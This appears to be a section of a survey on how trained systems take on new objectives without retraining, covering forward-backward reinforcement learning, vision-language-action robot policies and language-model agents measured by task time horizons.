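Touati and colleagues' 2022 comparison covered 13 tasks, including making a simulated cheetah run forward and backward. One forward-backward network did well across the cheetah tasks after training on data collected by exploring without those rewards. Sekar and colleagues had earlier found that data from an agent learning only to run forward was a poor basis for learning to run backward.

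### Scores against agents trained for each task

For the same comparison, Touati and colleagues trained the forward-backward method and ten versions of successor features on recordings from a maze and three simulated bodies. Each *z* had 50 numbers, or 100 in the maze. Outside the maze, they specified each task with the rewards of 10,000 sampled states. For reference, they also trained TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, separately for each task on the same recordings.

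The forward-backward method averaged 81% of TD3's score, and 85% on one of the three sets of recordings. Successor features averaged 74% at best, using features that change slowly as the agent moves, like the sine and cosine on the ring. Most other ways of learning features gave inconsistent results. All the environments were deterministic and fairly small, so the next step was to try harder problems.

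*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a simulated humanoid with 23 powered body parts. The controller, Meta Motivo, was trained in the simulator and on about 29 hours of human motion capture. A separate network learned to distinguish the controller's movements from the human ones, and the controller received a bonus for movements that looked human.

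The researchers tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and 990 new motions to copy. In the table, ASE is an earlier controller that can also take new rewards without further training, and PHC is a specialist method for copying motions. The search program used a perfect copy of the simulator.

| System | Work for each new task | Average reward | Poses reached | New motions copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
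| TD3 | Training from scratch | 250 | 98% | – |
| PHC | Training from scratch | – | – | 94% |
| Search program | Search during the task | 179 | 73% | – |
| Meta Motivo | Computing *z* | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| Meta Motivo, larger network | Computing *z* | 180 | 66% | 84% |
| ASE | Computing its own label | 106 | 22% | 40% |

Meta Motivo earned 61% as much reward as TD3, and the larger network earned 72%. TD3's figures use the best of five training runs, so the comparison slightly favors TD3. The original network needed about 12 seconds to process a new reward and carry out a ten-second task, while the search program needed at least 30 minutes.

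TD3 often scored higher than Meta Motivo by moving in ways that no person would, which explains some of the gap. When 50 people compared clips of the reward tasks, they judged that the two succeeded about equally often, but they found Meta Motivo more natural in 83% of cases and TD3 more natural in 4%. A user who cares only about the stated reward does worse with Meta Motivo, but a user who also wants humanlike movement and didn't specify it may prefer it.

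Meta Motivo did poorly on movements on the ground, which are unlike most of its motion data, and it can't handle objects or find its way around a room. Researchers have since applied the approach to humanoid robots. *OMG* (2026) lists BFM-Zero as another forward-backward controller that can both copy motions and reach goals. *OMG* itself covers the step before control, turning speech, text or other human input into motions for a robot to follow.

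### Problems in training

A forward-backward network can have serious errors even when its policies look reasonable. Expected visits can't be negative, for example. Yet in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found many negative estimates and many absurdly large ones in networks trained on recordings of a simulated walker. They attribute this partly to actions missing from the recordings. The network can overrate such an action, the policy then chooses it, and no recorded outcome corrects the mistake. Their remedy, BREEZE, keeps the policy close to recorded actions and uses more expressive networks. It matched or nearly matched the best results on their benchmarks, while simply enlarging the original networks brought no measurable gain.

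Collecting fresh experience can help too. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a forward-backward network only on 30 million recorded steps from Meta Motivo's practice, it did substantially worse than Meta Motivo. But collecting experience requires a good way to explore, and the forward-backward method doesn't provide one. Touati and Ollivier's agent explored by following policies with labels chosen at random.

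When the training data covers some situations better than others, an agent can do well on one objective and fail on a similar one. In one set of maze results in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), eight agents scored between 557 and 943 for reaching the top-left corner, but all eight scored 0 for reaching the bottom-right, possibly because that corner was rare in the data.

The method is also hard to train because F and the policies depend on each other, so each change to one gives the other a new target. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, tested the method on a problem with only three states and three actions. After 100,000 updates, small errors remained that should have vanished. They then removed *z* from F, so that F describes only the policy that collected the data. This "one-step" version converged almost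 exactly.

The one-step version raised the average score on four tasks with a four-legged robot from 246 to 645, and on four cheetah tasks from 271 to 378, although it did slightly worse with the walker. However, it improves on the recorded behavior only once. If the user reverses the reward, the policy picks the action that was worst under the old reward, but it ranks actions as if the data-collecting policy would choose every later action, a flaw similar to that of the inverted chess engines.

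Networks that accept any reward function also seem to be worse at reaching ordinary goals than networks trained only for that. In the same study, the forward-backward method reached 25% of the goals in OGBench's large ant maze, and the one-step version reached 30%. Park and colleagues' contrastive goal-conditioned policy had reached 83% with the same type of recordings. The implementations differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

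### What "any reward" requires

Touati and Ollivier's theorem covers every bounded reward function, but it assumes that F and B are exact. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach proved that exactness requires lists at least as long as the number of combinations of state and action. The robot on nine tiles with four moves would need 36 numbers, or nine if rewards depend only on the tile. A robot with continuous positions would need infinitely many. With any shorter list, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

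If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the estimated visits, measured relative to how common each state is in the data, are wrong by at most ε on average, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ), or 30ε with a discount of 0.9. This guarantee applies only where the error is small for the reward in question, and a short list can't make it small for every reward.

A short list leaves out some information about the reward. As Touati and Ollivier write, "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0." Suppose B gives each of the robot's tiles a single number, −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. A charger in the top-right corner then produces the same *z* as one in the bottom-right corner, so the robot behaves identically for both. Two equal chargers, one in each top corner, cancel out, and the robot acts as if there were no reward.

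If the top-middle tile is worth 5 and the bottom-right tile is worth 1, *z* is positive and the robot moves toward the right-hand column. It goes for the smaller reward because its representation does not encode the larger one.

Some objectives are not reward functions. A user might want the robot to spend equal time on each of the nine tiles. If the robot can stay on a tile, equal time is the best long-run behavior only if every tile has the same reward, and then every other behavior is equally good. Even an exact forward-backward network therefore has no *z* that singles out equal time.

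### A hidden prior over objectives

Some different reward functions must share the same short list *z*, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, argues that this choice depends on the *prior*, meaning how likely each reward function is to come up. To get the best average performance, the policy for a given *z* should be optimal for the prior-weighted average of all the reward functions that share that *z*.

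Ollivier worked out an extreme case in which an agent can jump to any state and *z* is a single number. If the prior is "white noise", meaning each state's reward is random and independent of the others, the best feature is positive at one state, negative at another and zero everywhere else. In effect, the agent compares the rewards of those two states and goes to the better one. With nine tiles whose random rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the agent averages about 0.56 per step, whereas an agent that knew all nine rewards would average about 1.49. Reversing the reward sends the agent to the other of its two tiles, even if a tile it never considers is now the best.

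This feature works badly under a different prior. If the reward is always a single charger on a random tile, the agent detects it only two times in nine. A feature with a different value for every tile would identify the charger each time, also using only one number. Agents using these two features could have the same body, environment and learning algorithm, but they would be good at different objectives because their designers expected different requests.

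Successor features implicitly use the white-noise prior when a reward is projected onto their features. The forward-backward method has no explicit prior, and Ollivier compares its aim to a world model's because it is meant to predict the long-term effects of many policies. But its lists of numbers are limited in length, so it still represents some rewards better than others. Touati and Ollivier expected it to learn broad, smooth patterns of reward before fine local detail. In a small maze, an agent using lists of 25 numbers often stopped right next to its target.

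Designers also add preferences deliberately. For Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the player's position, which made the problem easier but excluded rewards that depend on where the monsters are. Di Ventura and colleagues describe another approach, which trains on a chosen mixture of reward functions based on target states, weighted sums and random neural networks. This at least makes the prior visible, so users can compare it with the objectives they have in mind.

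The prior may matter less in some settings. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (Ollivier, 2025) shows that the same features are best for three very different families of objectives: a random target state, random rewards everywhere, and a few random rewards in scattered places. However, the proof assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, typically the one that collected the data. This assumption itself strongly favors some objectives, since those that call for very different behavior are out of reach whatever the features are.

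The formula for *z* works the same way for every reward function, but the trained network handles some reward functions better than others. This bias in competence can appear even if the network has no goal of its own. It can be hard to notice because the network returns a confident-looking policy for every *z*, even one computed from a reward that it mostly cannot represent. Meta Motivo's bias is easier to see. Part of its training used labels computed from human motions, part used states it had visited, and only the rest used labels spread evenly over all directions. The negative of a label for a human walk would therefore have come up mainly in that last part, and the bonus for human-looking movement would still have applied.

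## Robots that take instructions in words

A forward-backward network accepts any reward function, but few people could write one for tidying a kitchen. Telling a robot to put the plates in the sink is much easier. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a trained network that takes an instruction and the images from a robot's cameras and outputs movements. The user changes the objective by typing a different sentence. This works only if training taught the network to connect sentences with behavior, and in many VLAs that connection is weak.

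### How the models work

π0.7, which the US company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, has the usual basic design. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe two connected networks. The larger one has 4 billion parameters and started out as Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned to interpret images and text. It processes the camera images and the instruction. The smaller one, the *action expert*, uses the larger network's internal activity to produce a short run of movement, the next 50 commands for the robot's joints. On most of the company's robots, that is one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces a new run from the latest images. The planning is amortized, so each run takes only 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute.

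VLAs learn mainly by imitation. People steer robots through tasks by remote control, and someone labels each recording with an instruction. Training then raises the average of

log π(a|v, ℓ),

where v is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction and a is the recorded action. There is no reward function, so the instruction has to specify the objective. But nothing in the formula makes the network use the instruction if the images alone are enough to predict the action.

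### Why a policy can do without the words

Suppose that whenever a cabinet appears in the training recordings, the robot opens it. The instruction "open the cabinet" then adds nothing to the images. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, make this precise with a rule of probability:

π(a|v, ℓ) = p(a|v) · p(ℓ|a, v) / p(ℓ|v).

The first factor is the probability of an action in this scene, regardless of the instruction. The fraction divides the probability of the instruction given the scene and the action by its probability given the scene alone. If each scene appears with only one task, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is also 1. The best policy is then p(a|v), which does not depend on the instruction.

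More generally, the words can't carry more information about the action than H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction left after seeing the scene. This is 0 bits if the scene appears with only one task and 2 bits if it appears with four equally common tasks.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy on simulated tabletop tasks with the instructions removed. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, while a similar policy with instructions succeeded in 47.8%. A good score on these tasks is therefore almost no evidence that a policy follows instructions.

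They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the words distinguish them. In the other suites, nearly every scene goes with a single task. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) used the same suites to test two models trained with English instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 (a predecessor of π0.7). They translated the instructions into nine other languages. The table combines the two studies and averages the results for the nine languages.

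| Suite | What differs between tasks | Policy trained without words | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, translated | π0.5, English | π0.5, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Layout | 90.2% | 97.6% | 57.5% | 97.8% | 70.6% |
| Object | Objects | 99.6% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 98.8% | 72.5% |
| Goal | Only the goal | 9.8% | 97.9% | 11.0% | 97.6% | 13.7% |
| Long | Objects, layout and goal | 86.0% | 94.5% | 75.6% | 93.4% | 73.0% |

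On the Goal suite, the policy given no instructions and the two models given translated instructions all scored about 10%, roughly what a policy would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the Object suite, where a policy can infer the task from the scene, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of attempts with French instructions, compared with 15.2% on the Goal suite.

On the Spatial suite, both models did much worse with instructions translated into a foreign language than the policy that had never received any words. The models were probably responding to the unfamiliar sentences in a harmful way instead of ignoring them. Dong and colleagues examined 100 failures and found that in 53 of them, the robot first went wrong while moving to its target.

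Translating an instruction changes its wording but not the objective. Dong and colleagues also found a partial fix that needs no retraining. When the robot's action depended most on the words, they shifted the network's internal state toward states recorded under English instructions. With Chinese instructions, this raised π0.5's average from 56.7% to 80.3%. Much of the missing skill must therefore have already been in the network, but the Chinese instructions didn't activate it.

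### Telling the robot to fetch something else

LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects in almost the same positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*, testing the original OpenVLA and two models that score above 90% on the standard test, π0.5 and its predecessor π0. Success fell to near zero when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task, even if the new task used familiar parts.

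Moving an object doesn't change the objective, so that result concerns a different weakness. Other trials tested the role of the words. When the researchers replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before. It also grasped at the bottle's usual position when the bottle was gone. This is an Object task, and the scene had always been enough to identify it, so the "xxx" result is less surprising.

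*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the objective more directly, by telling models to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for the alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robots still tended to go for the soup. They kept their skill at fetching things but used it for the old objective, which is a different failure from being unable to work out how to reach the new one.

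The same study also gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. The model's success on the Object suite hardly changed, as expected. But Fei and colleagues reported a large drop only on the Long suite, which is hard to reconcile with the Goal results above. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a blank instruction doesn't indicate which task to do.

Some newer training methods try to make a robot's actions depend more on the instruction. LangForce rewards a policy for actions from which one could infer the instruction. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead train the action expert on images and movements first and introduce language afterwards. They tested several methods on LIBERO-PRO tasks in which the instruction names a different object in the same scene. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

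| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| LangForce | 48% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| APT, best version | 62% | 17% | 20% | 12% |

The remedies help, but most attempts at a new objective still fail. LangForce also did worse than π0.5 in every suite when the objects were moved and the instruction stayed the same. In that test, π0.5 scored 38% on the Goal suite, where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce makes a policy rely so much on the words that it makes too little use of the objects' positions.

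### Training in which the words are necessary

These failures might only show that LIBERO is poorly suited to teaching language. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore built training scenes for *RoboFollow* that each allow 4 to 16 tasks. On average, seeing the scene leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO, of which 0.83 come from the Goal suite.

They fine-tuned nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each of 75 tasks. They measured task success and an *Intent Score*, which gives credit when the robot goes for the right object or place, even if it then fails the task. The table shows π0.5's average Intent Score over four kinds of scene.

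| Test | With the instruction | With an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions and layouts | 92% | 15% |
| Objects swap places | 56% | 8% |
| New combinations of familiar words, same layout | 39% | 14% |
| Both changes | 36% | 12% |

π0.5 clearly used the words here, since it was nearly helpless without them. It had learned to tell familiar instructions apart but often failed when the same words appeared in a new combination. The third row is the closest to a pure change of objective, because the layout and the required movements are both familiar.

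π0.5 usually succeeded when it went for the right target, so most of the difficulty was in choosing it. Across all the tests, its Intent Score averaged 55.7%, and its score for physically completing those steps averaged 53.0%.

Using a better vision-language network didn't solve this. The fine-tuned network inside π0.5 answered only 3 of 20 questions about the objects in one type of scene, while a newer network, Qwen3-VL, answered 19. But a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL also did badly with new instructions in those scenes, with an Intent Score of 31% for new combinations of words, compared with 38% for π0.5 trained on the same scenes. Evidently, the action expert doesn't necessarily use what the network can answer about a scene. LangForce didn't close the gap either.

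Guo and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real robot. π0.5 successfully followed instructions from its training in 20 of 40 attempts and new instructions in 6 of 40. The new instructions involved different tasks, so some of the drop may be because those tasks were harder.

### Other tests from 2026

Standard scores are a poor guide to this weakness, even for newer models. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released systems. All six averaged between 96.5% and 98.1% on ordinary LIBERO, but the best and worst were 31 points apart when the instructions were reworded. The gap was still 23 points among the three systems whose setups the researchers could match most closely to the official ones.

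*World action models*, a newer type of policy, also predict how the scene will change. According to *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), they too tend to carry out the instruction that went with a scene in training, even when given a different one. A weak signal from the new instruction competes inside the network with a signal associated with the old behavior. Adjusting either signal improved performance substantially without any training. The researchers also added a small output layer to a model, trained the model to identify the object that a changed instruction refers to, and then removed the layer. The model's success at following instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%.

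Models that drive cars have a similar problem. *Language2Drive* (2026) keeps the starting scene fixed and gives the model two different instructions, both of which are feasible. In 93.2% of successful drives, the model failed when given the other instruction. Usually it repeated the same behavior for both instructions. A driving score that counts each success separately would not show this.

Users may also want to tell a robot how to do a task, as well as what task to do. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes between these two kinds of instruction and finds that models are consistently weak at following the "how" kind, including models designed to follow instructions better. It suggests that training may teach a model to treat a sentence mainly as a label for a task. A label can select a stored behavior but doesn't help much in adjusting it.

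### What π0.7 receives besides an instruction

Physical Intelligence took a different approach with π0.7 by describing the training recordings in much more detail. Its earlier models received a short description of the task. A prompt for π0.7 can also contain the next step, the desired speed, a quality rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the robot makes a mistake, and up to three images of how the scene should soon look. During training, Ai and colleagues randomly left out most of these parts, so the model can work with almost any combination of them.

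The ratings let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them when a user wants good work. At test time, the researchers always asked for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding experiment, adding lower-quality recordings improved the version trained with ratings but could worsen the version trained without ratings.

A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces the *subgoal images*. It receives the current camera images and the next step in words, and draws the scene as it should look when the step is complete. The system requests new images whenever the step changes or after four seconds. π0.7 acts much like a goal-conditioned policy, finding movements that lead from the current view to the pictured one. The generator learned from web images and videos as well as robot recordings, so it can depict many results that no robot in the training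 data produced.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of the 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of them than π0.5 or its successor π0.6. It was also better at unusual requests, such as picking up "the object I would use to eat soup", and subgoal images improved these results further.

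### Doing the opposite of the training data

The most relevant tests require the robot to reverse a habit from its training. In the training data, clearing a table always meant putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. In "Reverse Bussing", the robot must put seven dishes and utensils in the trash and five pieces of trash in the dish bin. The movements are familiar, so only the pairing of objects with bins is new. The robot gets one point for each object in its new bin, so sorting everything in the usual way would score 0 out of 12.

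The other test, "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", requires the robot to take a plate out of the microwave and put it in the fridge. The company had collected recordings of robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but none of the reverse.

π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks. The earlier models struggled, which agrees with the academic results for π0.5. On the fridge task, Ai and colleagues describe the subgoal images as critical for success. The instruction alone was apparently not enough to overcome the habit, but the image generator could turn it into a picture of the desired result, which the policy could then pursue. In this case, the ability to accept the new objective came partly from a second network.

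The fridge task is scored less strictly than Reverse Bussing. Four of its six points are for opening and closing the two doors, which the usual task also involves. A robot that followed the old routine could in principle earn most of the points without moving the plate to the fridge. The average fridge score is therefore weaker evidence of a reversed objective than the Reverse Bussing score.

Ai and colleagues report success rates across their experiments that often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data and range from 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. This drop is moderate compared with the collapse on LIBERO-PRO. But the new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, and most had no specialist for comparison.

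One test of π0.7 changed the robot's body but kept an old objective, folding shirts. The model had no folding data for the new body, a pair of large industrial arms, and it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded shirts with those arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

### The air fryer

A new objective can also require a longer plan than the robot has learned. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that a robot given the single instruction to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as opening the air fryer and then picking up the potato.

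With this kind of coaching, the robot controls its own movements but the person does much of the planning. The intermediate photos that V-JEPA 2-AC needed also shifted planning from the robot to a person. Ai and colleagues then used the coaching instructions to train a higher-level policy that produces the steps itself. On five tasks, including the air fryer and Reverse Fridge to Microwave, the combined system roughly matched live coaching. It needed no new recordings of movements, but it had been trained further on the task, so the result was no longer zero-shot.

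It is also unclear how new the task was. After a long search, the company found two recordings of robots closing an air fryer, along with related data from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It described these as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the DROID video shows an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that, with such a large dataset, they can't be sure which tasks are truly new, but they argue that they want the model to recombine familiar skills.

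That argument seems reasonable for a company that wants a useful robot. The distinction matters more for judging how freely objectives and skills combine, because a robot that has seen nearly the same task has already partly trained for the objective. Reverse Bussing is better evidence on this question because the closest training data would lead the robot to do the wrong thing.

### How far the evidence conflicts

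The academic tests and the company's tests mostly cover different systems. The academic benchmarks usually test a released model after further training on a few dozen tasks. Lian and colleagues note that such narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, so it may cause part of the failure to follow new instructions. Guo and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the wording and the training length, and the gap remained. But all their versions of π0.5 had been fine-tuned on a small set of scenes, and π0.7 was not among the nine policies they tested.

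The company used π0.7 without training it further for each task, and its data covered far more homes, robots and activities. One experiment supports the company's view that this variety matters. When the researchers removed the most varied 20% of the robot data, performance on new short tasks fell substantially, but removing a random 20% did much less harm. They also excluded from training all recordings that robots had made on their own during tests of generalization.

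However, the company chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models. π0.7 also differs from π0.5 in its data, memory and prompts, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much each contributed.

The academic evidence establishes that a robot can have the skill an instruction calls for and still carry out its old task. Broader training probably reduces this problem, based on π0.7's results, but they don't show by how much. A paired test like the one for driving models would measure it better. A robot would clear the same table twice, once with the usual instruction and once with the reversed one, and would get credit only if it sorted the objects correctly both times.

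## Language-model agents given arbitrary tasks by prompt

A *language-model agent* is a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can carry out a task as well as write about one. A user changes its objective by typing a new request, called a *prompt*, without changing the network's weights. Language models train mostly on text, so they have had far more training in using sentences than a robot that doesn't follow a new instruction, which has usually learned to act on what its cameras show.

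### The agent loop

The model itself produces only text, and a surrounding program, the *scaffold*, turns some of that text into actions. A typical scaffold works like this:

1. It gives the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes some reasoning, followed by either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a final answer.
3. If the model wrote a tool call, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the end of the text.
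4. The model reads the longer text and continues from step 2.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or text. Anything the agent learns during the task is stored in this growing record, since the weights don't change.

The agent is in effect a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is a passage of text. Its planning is partly amortized, because the network can propose sensible actions immediately. It can also plan explicitly by comparing several plans in its written reasoning, but it may not do so, whereas a tree search always scores its branches by the objective.

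Suppose a user gives the same model three jobs: repairing a billing program that fails a test, finding out whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n*, and recommending which of two research proposals a charity should fund.

| Stage | Billing program | Prime numbers | Research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | Run the failing test | Run a program that tries *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on | Open both documents |
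| Result | Three items at 0.10 add up to 0.30000000000000004 | The first failure is *n* = 40, which gives 1,681 | The text of the proposals |
| Next step | Store prices as whole cents and run the test again | Look for factors of 1,681 | Search for related work and compare the plans |
| Reason for stopping | The test passes | 1,681 is 41 × 41 | The model has written a recommendation |

The weights and the scaffold are the same in every column. The last tool call shows whether the agent has succeeded at the first two jobs. No result could show this for the proposals, so the agent stops when it has written something that looks finished.

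### How a text predictor learns to take instructions

A model trained only to predict text doesn't reliably do what a prompt asks. If the prompt is "Explain the tides to a child", a likely continuation is another exercise, as on a worksheet. OpenAI changed this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) by training GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, then training it further with a reward model, as in the earlier GPT-2 experiment but with prompts that covered many kinds of request. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The trained models also followed some instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in the training.

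*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) tested transfer to new kinds of task more strictly. The researchers grouped over 60 sets of language tasks by type and trained a model with 137 billion parameters on instructions for every type except the one they would test. The model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 sets from types it had not trained on. The same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar types of task. The researchers suggested that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. The ability to take a new objective from a sentence therefore depended on the model's size as well as the variety of its training.

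Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding.

### Measuring agents by the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers fit a logistic curve to an agent's results, which one can write as

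P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is eight hours, the agent should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, not the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter.

METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Nobody retrains the model between tasks, so its score depends on how well the same weights work for many objectives. These objectives are fairly similar, since most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check nearly all the results. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people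 between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

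The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks, and many of the human times in the new set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found the step from three minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

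### Mathematics, proteins and software

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, shows how widely the objectives can vary. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a linear-time algorithm that finds the links that connect a network with the least total weight, without using randomness. The problem had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three researchers credited the model with all the main ideas and described their own work as checking, simplifying and clarifying.

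The same month, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a job researchers usually give to specialized biology models. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to the news site UA.News. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result doesn't show that a general model can replace them.

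In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days. Language models also compete with classical planners on formal planning tasks and generate the programs in systems such as AlphaEvolve. They serve a wider range of objectives without retraining than any chess engine or robot policy.

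### When the agent has to discover the aim

In all of those cases, the user stated the objective. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, instead puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules or how to win. The agent has to infer the goal by trying actions and watching what changes, and then pursue it. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

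By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026), so much of an agent's competence at a new objective can depend on its scaffold. Mowshowitz reports elsewhere that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

To do well on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent also has to assume that a strange environment contains something worth achieving, and then look for it. A classical planner makes no such assumption. If its goal is empty, it has nothing to do, since every state already satisfies that goal. The agent's assumption must come from its training or from the general instructions in its setup, since it isn't told the particular aim.

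### Objectives without a checkable result

Agents do less well when results can't be checked automatically. In November tests, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

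*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well a model chooses the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model matched experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, a little over a third of the way from chance (50%) to the estimated human score of 77%. With so few pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%, so even the best score is only weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November on newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). GPT-6.2 Astra is also the model behind the network algorithm.

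One likely reason for the gap is training. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A program can run a test or check a proof millions of times, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction is good. Experts can rate proposals, but their ratings are expensive and they often disagree.

A check also helps while the agent is working. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If it can recognize a correct answer, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of finding one. If it can't, it has to pick one of the ten answers blindly, so its chance is still 20%.

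The quality of the check matters even in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on October 6, many with formal versions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others.

OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks its staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from staff getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied by type of work. Agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software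 engineering*). Engineers can test such code, so ease of checking can't fully explain where agents succeed.

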